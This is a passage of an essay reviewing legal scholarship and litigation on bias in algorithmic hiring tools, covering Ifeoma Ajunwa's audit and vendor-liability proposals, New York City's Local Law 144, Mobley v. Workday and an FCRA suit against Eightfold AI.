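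Ajunwa responds to concerns about cost by arguing that audits add no new burden if employers already owe a duty of care, because audits only specify how to fulfill it. Anyone who doubts that the duty exists will find this circular. She adds that self-audits should cost nothing extra once the software is designed to retain the right records. That may be true of counting which applicants advanced, but someone still has to pay for the redesign and the outside auditor.

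### The law New York City passed

In February 2020, members of the New York City Council introduced a bill that Ajunwa described as similar to her proposal. It would have banned the sale of hiring tools without a recent bias audit, and the audit would have covered every characteristic protected by the city's employment discrimination law, including age, disability and caregiver status. In 2021, the council enacted a much narrower version, Local Law 144. The law, in force since July 2023, puts the duty on employers, who usually lease their software, and its audits cover only race, ethnicity and sex.

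An independent auditor must test the tool every year. For software that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". The employer must post a summary online and notify applicants that it uses the tool. The law does not require the ratio to reach 0.8 or any other level.

| Element | Ajunwa's scheme | Local Law 144 |
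|---|---|---|
| Internal audits | Regular | None required |
| Outside audits | Periodic, by a certifier | Yearly, by an auditor the employer hires |
| Demographic data | Mandatory, but hidden until after the decision | Auditors exclude people of unknown race or sex and report their number |
| Unfinished applications | Employers keep the records | No duty to count them |
| Union role | Bargaining over data and criteria | None |
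| Evidence of bias | Employers correct it | No duty to correct it |

### Few employers published an audit

Five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The study could not establish that the other employers, about 95% of the sample, were breaking the law by not posting an audit. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two companies can use the same software and only one of them may need an audit. The employer decides whether its use meets any of these conditions. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell from a missing audit whether the employer needed one.

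Employers also have a reason not to publish audit results. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination suit based on an unfavorable audit could cost far more. Kim warned in 2017 that fear of liability might discourage employers from checking for bias, and Local Law 144 doesn't protect them from liability if they do. Some employers apparently stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

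The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints to enforce the law, and applicants can't sue under it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints. State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department struggled most when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants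 in those cases also have no reason to file the complaints that the department relies on.

### What the published audits contained

*Auditing the Audits*, which Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference on algorithmic fairness, is the fullest study of the audits themselves. They spent hundreds of hours searching employers', vendors' and auditors' websites, and by early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

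In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of the ratios in their smaller sample were above 0.8. Both findings can be right, because a single report may contain dozens of ratios and one low ratio puts an audit in the 53%.

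Missing data makes all these ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several these applicants outnumbered everyone else. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratios by supposing that every unknown applicant belonged to one group. Suppose the earlier example, without the blocked women, also included 100 people of unknown sex. If all 100 were women whom the software rejected, the women's rate would be 136 out of 900, or 15.1%, and the ratio would drop from 0.85 to 0.76. If all 100 were women who advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.31. Across the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

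Some audits had little to do with real hiring. Three quarters of the reports used historical data. The law lets auditors pool this data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Reports that JetBlue, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools seemed to share results from the same analyses. Another 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random.

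For software that scores applicants without selecting them, the law requires auditors to calculate the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the rates are 5% for women and 15% for men, and the ratio falls to 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting disparities at every point in the distribution of scores. They also recommend a central public archive of audits, partly because employers were replacing old reports with new ones at the same web address.

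### Faults of the law and faults of audits

Most of these failures come from the drafting of Local Law 144. A legislature could stop employers from deciding whether the law applies to them, forbid pooling, replace the median test, and give an agency the power to inspect. Ajunwa's scheme would also fix the largest statistical problem, since mandatory tear-off sheets would leave few applicants of unknown race or sex. New York's experience is therefore weak evidence against her proposal, which the city never tried. It does count against her hope that public reputation will keep employers and certifiers honest, because job seekers could rarely find the audits, let alone compare them.

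Better drafting would not fix every problem with audits. An audit of one tool misses what happens when several tools and a human manager act in sequence. It also does not test whether the tool measures anything useful. Software that scored applicants at random would measure nothing, but with enough applicants it would select groups at nearly equal rates and pass. In *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle* (2022), Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and Rumman Chowdhury argued that hiring tools often rest on pseudoscientific ideas about personality and ability, which the usual audits do not examine. Passing an audit can therefore make a worthless product look credible. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening was free of "any biases", though the public version of the audit did not appear to say how many applicants were in each group.

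Ajunwa has a partial answer, because she also wants selection criteria to meet the Uniform Guidelines. But the Guidelines accept a significant correlation, a standard Kim considered nearly empty for data-mined models. In 2021 Ajunwa also looked favorably on video games that claim to measure applicants' "social intelligence", the kind of claim Sloane and her co-authors would want to examine first. Ajunwa was closer to their position by 2023, when she told the EEOC that video interviewing with facial analysis resembles phrenology and that the law should ban it.

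Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, are more optimistic about what an outsider can learn. They argue that courts often can't tell whether a person discriminated because human motives are so ambiguous, whereas people can examine an algorithm if the right safeguards exist. This supports Ajunwa's record-keeping rules more than her certification mark, since nobody can examine data that the employer has deleted. Even incomplete compliance with New York's audit law might help plaintiffs. OnLabor, drawing on Selbst's work, suggests that audit documents could show whether an employer knew of a tool's effects or tested alternatives. The public summaries contain little of this, so a plaintiff would still have to get the documents from the employer.

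### Regulators and state rules

Kim now puts more weight on regulation than she did in 2017. Kim (2025), in *Algorithmic Governance and Nondiscrimination Rights in the Workplace*, argues that individual data rights have limited value because algorithmic discrimination is systemic, and that broad regulatory oversight can help. This argument fits what went wrong in New York, where the law relied on applicants to read the notices and audits and protect themselves. The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination*, a 2026 summary of a recent article by Kim, reports that she wants to combine oversight with discrimination law. Bias audits can catch a problem early, but they don't compensate anyone the software has already harmed.

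In *Automated Governance*, Ajunwa (2023) proposes that the EEOC and the Federal Trade Commission use their own automated tools to detect discrimination by businesses. In her testimony that year, she suggested that the EEOC could offer employers audits using these tools or use the tools in its investigations. She proposed an advisory council of technologists and social scientists and review by Congress as safeguards. An agency with its own tools would not have to wait for a complaint, though it would still need the employer's data and the will to investigate.

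For now, states and cities are doing more than the federal government. New York City's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Colorado's 2024 AI law called for regular impact assessments and set out a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, close to the duty Ajunwa describes. In August 2025, the state legislature failed to agree on amendments and postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026.

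California's Civil Rights Council took a different approach in rules that came into force in October 2025. Employers must keep data from automated decision systems for four years, a version of Ajunwa's retention requirement. The rules do not require audits, but they make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence when an applicant sues, so an employer that never checked its software may have to explain why.

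## Liability for hiring platforms, and how courts and scholars use her work

Audit laws such as New York City's put no duty on the vendors of hiring software. Ajunwa would hold these vendors liable alongside employers. In a short essay, *The Algorithmic Capture of Employment and the Tertius Bifrons*, she wrote that only employers had so far been liable for employment discrimination, and that the law should examine how the makers of hiring systems could share that liability.

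Several parties can contribute to a biased result. Ajunwa cites the researcher Jatinder Singh, who asked whether the blame belongs to the algorithm's creator, whoever chose the training data, or the algorithm itself. In her 2020 article, she proposes a fiduciary duty for vendors and discrimination per se for employers, and makes an argument from credit-reporting law that might apply to both.

### What the early vendors advertised

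Ajunwa's evidence about vendors comes partly from *Platforms at Work* (2019), an archival study she wrote with Daniel Greene. They used 135 texts to trace the development of hiring platforms from 1990 to 2006, examining the features vendors advertised and the language they used. One advertised purpose was to reduce bias by "replacing messy human decisions with a neutral technical process". Yet Unicru, an early vendor, encouraged clients in its manuals to "clone your best people" by identifying employees with high sales. If a store's best sellers are mostly young white men, software that looks for similar people will tend to find more young white men. Ajunwa and Greene concluded that an algorithm's definition of "fit" can itself become a vehicle for bias.

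The Unicru manuals support the case for vendor liability because they show a vendor advising employers on whom to look for, not just supplying a tool. But marketing texts and manuals can't show how the software scored anyone. The archive also ends a decade before Barocas and Selbst published the final version of their article, so it is better evidence of how the industry began than of what its products do now.

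### The two-faced broker

Ajunwa describes a hiring platform as a broker between applicant and employer. She draws on the sociologist Georg Simmel and on later research into organizations, which distinguish two kinds of broker. The *tertius iungens* ("the third who joins") brings two parties together for their mutual benefit, while the *tertius gaudens* ("the third who enjoys") profits from keeping them apart. Ajunwa adds the *tertius bifrons*, or "two-faced third", a broker that serves itself and one of the parties while appearing to serve both. Only employers can have a hiring platform customized, but applicants may think it is working for them because it makes applying easy.

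She calls the power behind this arrangement "platform authoritarianism". People must deal with a platform on its creators' terms or not at all. An applicant has to provide all the data the form requires and has no control over how the platform presents her to the employer. If the form offered only "yes" and "no", the applicant in the earlier example who couldn't work evenings would have no way to explain that her mother might babysit on Thursdays.

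Ajunwa concludes that vendors should owe applicants a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the applicants' interests first. The idea comes from the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who argued that companies holding people's personal information can be "information fiduciaries" with a duty not to use it against them. Ajunwa keeps the duty but rejects Balkin's comparison of the relationship to that of doctor and patient, which she considers too kind to the platforms. In her view, a platform violates the duty by brokering applicants' information in a way inconsistent with their best interests.

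Lina Khan and David Pozen had already criticized Balkin's idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). On Ajunwa's account, they doubted that it would adequately address platforms' abuse of information, and thought it might ignore the deeper problems of market dominance and surveillance-based business models. They also warned that it encourages complacency about structural power and leads people to give up too early on stronger public regulation. Their criticism also applies to Ajunwa's proposal, though they were not writing about her.

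She replied that she found fiduciary duties useful for one type of platform, as one of several checks, and was not trying to decide whether they could solve the problems of online platforms in general. She compared legal scholars to the blind men who each grasp a different part of the elephant. This is a fair answer to the charge of complacency, since she also wants mandatory audits and a new claim under Title VII. A more basic difficulty remains, because an employer pays the platform to screen people out, and being screened out is rarely in an applicant's best interests. Taken literally, her duty would forbid the platform's ordinary business. A narrower duty, to handle applicants' data honestly and not to discriminate with it, would avoid the problem but would not be much like the duty a doctor owes.

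### Applicants as consumers

Ajunwa's credit-reporting argument depends less on trust. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers more than credit bureaus. It defines a consumer reporting agency as anyone who, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to provide reports to third parties. A consumer report is a communication from such an agency that bears on matters such as a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics, and that the recipient will use to judge eligibility for credit, insurance or employment. Ajunwa cites a 2016 article by Pauline Kim and Erika Hanson that examines how the act applies to data-driven hiring.

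Ajunwa's two examples are Monster and Paycor, both of which she argues produce consumer reports. Monster's terms allowed it to collect information about people from public websites and add it to their profiles. For $399, an employer could post a job for sixty days and receive 20 recommended résumés. Paycor turned résumés into standardized profiles and gave employers access to background checks by other companies. Monster is the better example because it could add information that the applicant never supplied. A program that only rearranges a résumé the applicant sent to the employer looks more like office software.

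A disclaimer doesn't exempt a vendor from the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In a 2013 case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rejected a disclaimer from Filiquarian, which sold a criminal records app while denying that it was a consumer reporting agency. Such agencies must also follow reasonable procedures to keep their files accurate. In *Thompson v. San Antonio Retail Merchants Association* (1982), a federal appeals court found a credit bureau negligent after it put someone else's bad credit history in the file of a man with the same name.

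Ajunwa considers a rebuttal based on Ryan Calo's argument that makers of open robots, like gun manufacturers, should not be responsible for what their customers do with them. She answers that a hiring platform's developers keep much more control, because they design the features that may enable discrimination and decide how the software captures, analyzes and presents each application.

She argues that the act could help plaintiffs because their files might show what an employer knew about them, or help establish a pattern across a protected group. She doesn't claim that the act forbids discrimination.

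### Other scholars on intermediaries

Barocas had reached a similar view of platforms by considering their design. In *Designing Against Discrimination in Online Markets* (2017), he and Karen Levy pointed out that a platform controls who is matched with whom and what users learn about each other, so its design choices can worsen discrimination even when the prejudice comes from its users. Ajunwa relies on them for this point and adds the fiduciary duty.

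In *Manipulating Opportunity* (2020), Kim turned to an earlier stage of hiring, when online platforms use predictions to decide who sees a job advertisement. Predictions based on past behavior can reproduce existing segregation between occupations. People who don't apply because they never saw the advertisement won't appear in any record of rejected applicants. Kim argued that these platforms may be liable under Title VII, and that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, should not protect them. As with employers, she doubted that lawsuits would be enough and preferred regulatory oversight. She and Ajunwa agree that vendors should be held responsible for discriminatory effects, but Kim bases that responsibility on Title VII, without arguing that the platform betrayed anyone's trust.

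Selbst and Barocas proposed a different route in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The FTC can act against a practice if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Selbst and Barocas argued that discriminatory AI can meet this test, so the FTC could reach vendors whom discrimination law may miss. Ajunwa's account of platform authoritarianism would help show that the injury can't reasonably be avoided, since an applicant who wants the job can't avoid the platform. By 2023 she also wanted the FTC involved. But this route depends on the FTC's willingness to act, and President Trump has told federal agencies to give disparate impact a low priority.

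### The ruling that vendors can be agents

*Mobley v. Workday* began in February 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and had not been offered one. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job with matching qualifications while he was already working there as a contractor. He submitted another application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50.

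Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she let the disparate impact claims in his second complaint go forward and dismissed the rest. Title VII defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated to it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, and that it makes no difference whether a person or a program does the rejecting. A spreadsheet company would not be liable if an employer used its software to sort applicants by birth date and then rejected the older ones, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision.

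Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it do not know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. It appeared to Lin that if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be.

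This gives Ajunwa much of the result she wanted, but for nearly the opposite reason. She would hold the platform liable because of what it owes the applicant, while Lin relied on what it does for the employer. Under Lin's approach, a platform can be liable even if it isn't two-faced and works openly for the employer.

The ruling also bears on Ajunwa's claim that applicants can't get the proof they need to start a case. Mobley had no hiring statistics, but Lin accepted his record of rejections, together with his allegations about biased training data, as enough to suggest a disparate impact. She compared his record to 100 qualified applicants like him all being rejected by a single employer. Few applicants have such a record, and someone the software rejected twice would still face the problem Ajunwa describes.

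Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination failed because knowing about a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it. This suggests that courts may not accept discrimination per se, at least where Ajunwa would infer intent from a failure to audit, because intent is even harder to show when a vendor never checked for the effect.

### What has happened since

On May 16, 2025, Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which other applicants over forty can choose to join. She found that Workday's use of AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" could be a single policy affecting all of them, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal standard at this stage is low. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) puts the possible size of the group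 in the millions. That July, Lin included people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday argued that HiredScore uses different algorithms, but Lin postponed that question until the stage when Workday can ask her to break up the group.

Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't allow applicants to bring disparate impact claims. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Lin rejected this argument in March 2026 and in July refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately. In June she had allowed claims under California law, even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)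 reports that she also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. Ajunwa wanted applicants to be able to challenge this kind of proxy variable, and the plaintiff is doing so under an existing statute.

| Theory in *Mobley* | Position after the 2026 rulings |
|---|---|
| Workday is an agent of employers | Accepted as a legal theory; the plaintiffs must still prove the facts |
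| Workday is an employment agency | Dismissed, because it does not find candidates for employers |
| Workday intended to discriminate | Dismissed, but Mobley may ask to restore it if evidence emerges |
| Disparate impact by race, age and disability | Going forward, except a claim about Asian American applicants, which the plaintiffs added improperly |
| Discrimination under California law | Going forward |

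No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Workday denies it, and says that its tools make no hiring decisions and that it rigorously tests them for harm to protected groups.

The plaintiffs can't see the data from that testing. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects it because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The ruling is a serious problem for anyone who hopes voluntary audits will produce evidence for applicants, since a company can involve its lawyers in them. It strengthens Ajunwa's case for legally required outside audits. It also makes her idea of letting employers use audits as a defense more attractive, because a defendant generally can't rely on privileged results in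 court while keeping them from the other side.

### The credit-reporting suit against Eightfold

In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI in a California state court. They allege that the company compiles data from online sources, including social media profiles, and sells employers rankings of candidates without letting the candidates correct mistakes. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that Eightfold's customers include Microsoft and Chevron. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), which lists the case in federal court, says the profiles described applicants with labels such as "team player" and "introvert".

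This is essentially the argument Ajunwa made about Monster. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* suggests that the suit could be the first to apply the act to an AI hiring tool. Ajunwa should not get sole credit for the theory, however, because Kim and Hanson's article came earlier.

The plaintiffs don't have to prove bias. If Eightfold willfully broke the act's rules, it would owe each of them between $100 and $1,000, according to the National Law Review. For a class of one million applicants, that comes to at least $100 million. This could put more pressure on vendors than New York City's fines did, but only to notify applicants and correct files. A vendor could do both and still rank people by an accurate proxy for race.

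Eightfold says it uses only data that candidates intentionally share or that its customers provide. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the act doesn't apply to software that analyzes such information for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The dispute therefore depends partly on the difference between Ajunwa's two examples. Eightfold resembles Monster if it adds material from the web, but the plaintiffs have a weaker case if it only processes what applicants submit. On October 1, Mills still treated the question as open in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026).

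### Who has taken up her proposals

Lin's 2024 order doesn't cite Ajunwa or any other legal scholar by name. But Lin counted the academic literature on biased algorithms cited in Mobley's complaint among her reasons for finding it plausible that the software had caused his rejections. She used that literature as evidence that such bias happens, and relied on the statutes and earlier cases for the law on vendors.

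Scholars and commentators have shown more interest in Ajunwa's remedies. Kwan and Kumar covered her proposed change to Title VII in their reviews of *The Quantified Worker*, and the labor law blog OnLabor discussed discrimination per se. These three works are a tiny sample, and book reviews would be expected to cover a book's proposals anyway. They show that others have discussed discrimination per se, but not how often scholars use it or whether they cite Ajunwa more for her diagnosis of the problem or for her work on audits.

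Ajunwa has testified to the House committee and the EEOC. California's rules on record-keeping and anti-bias testing resemble what she asked for, but that doesn't establish that she influenced them.
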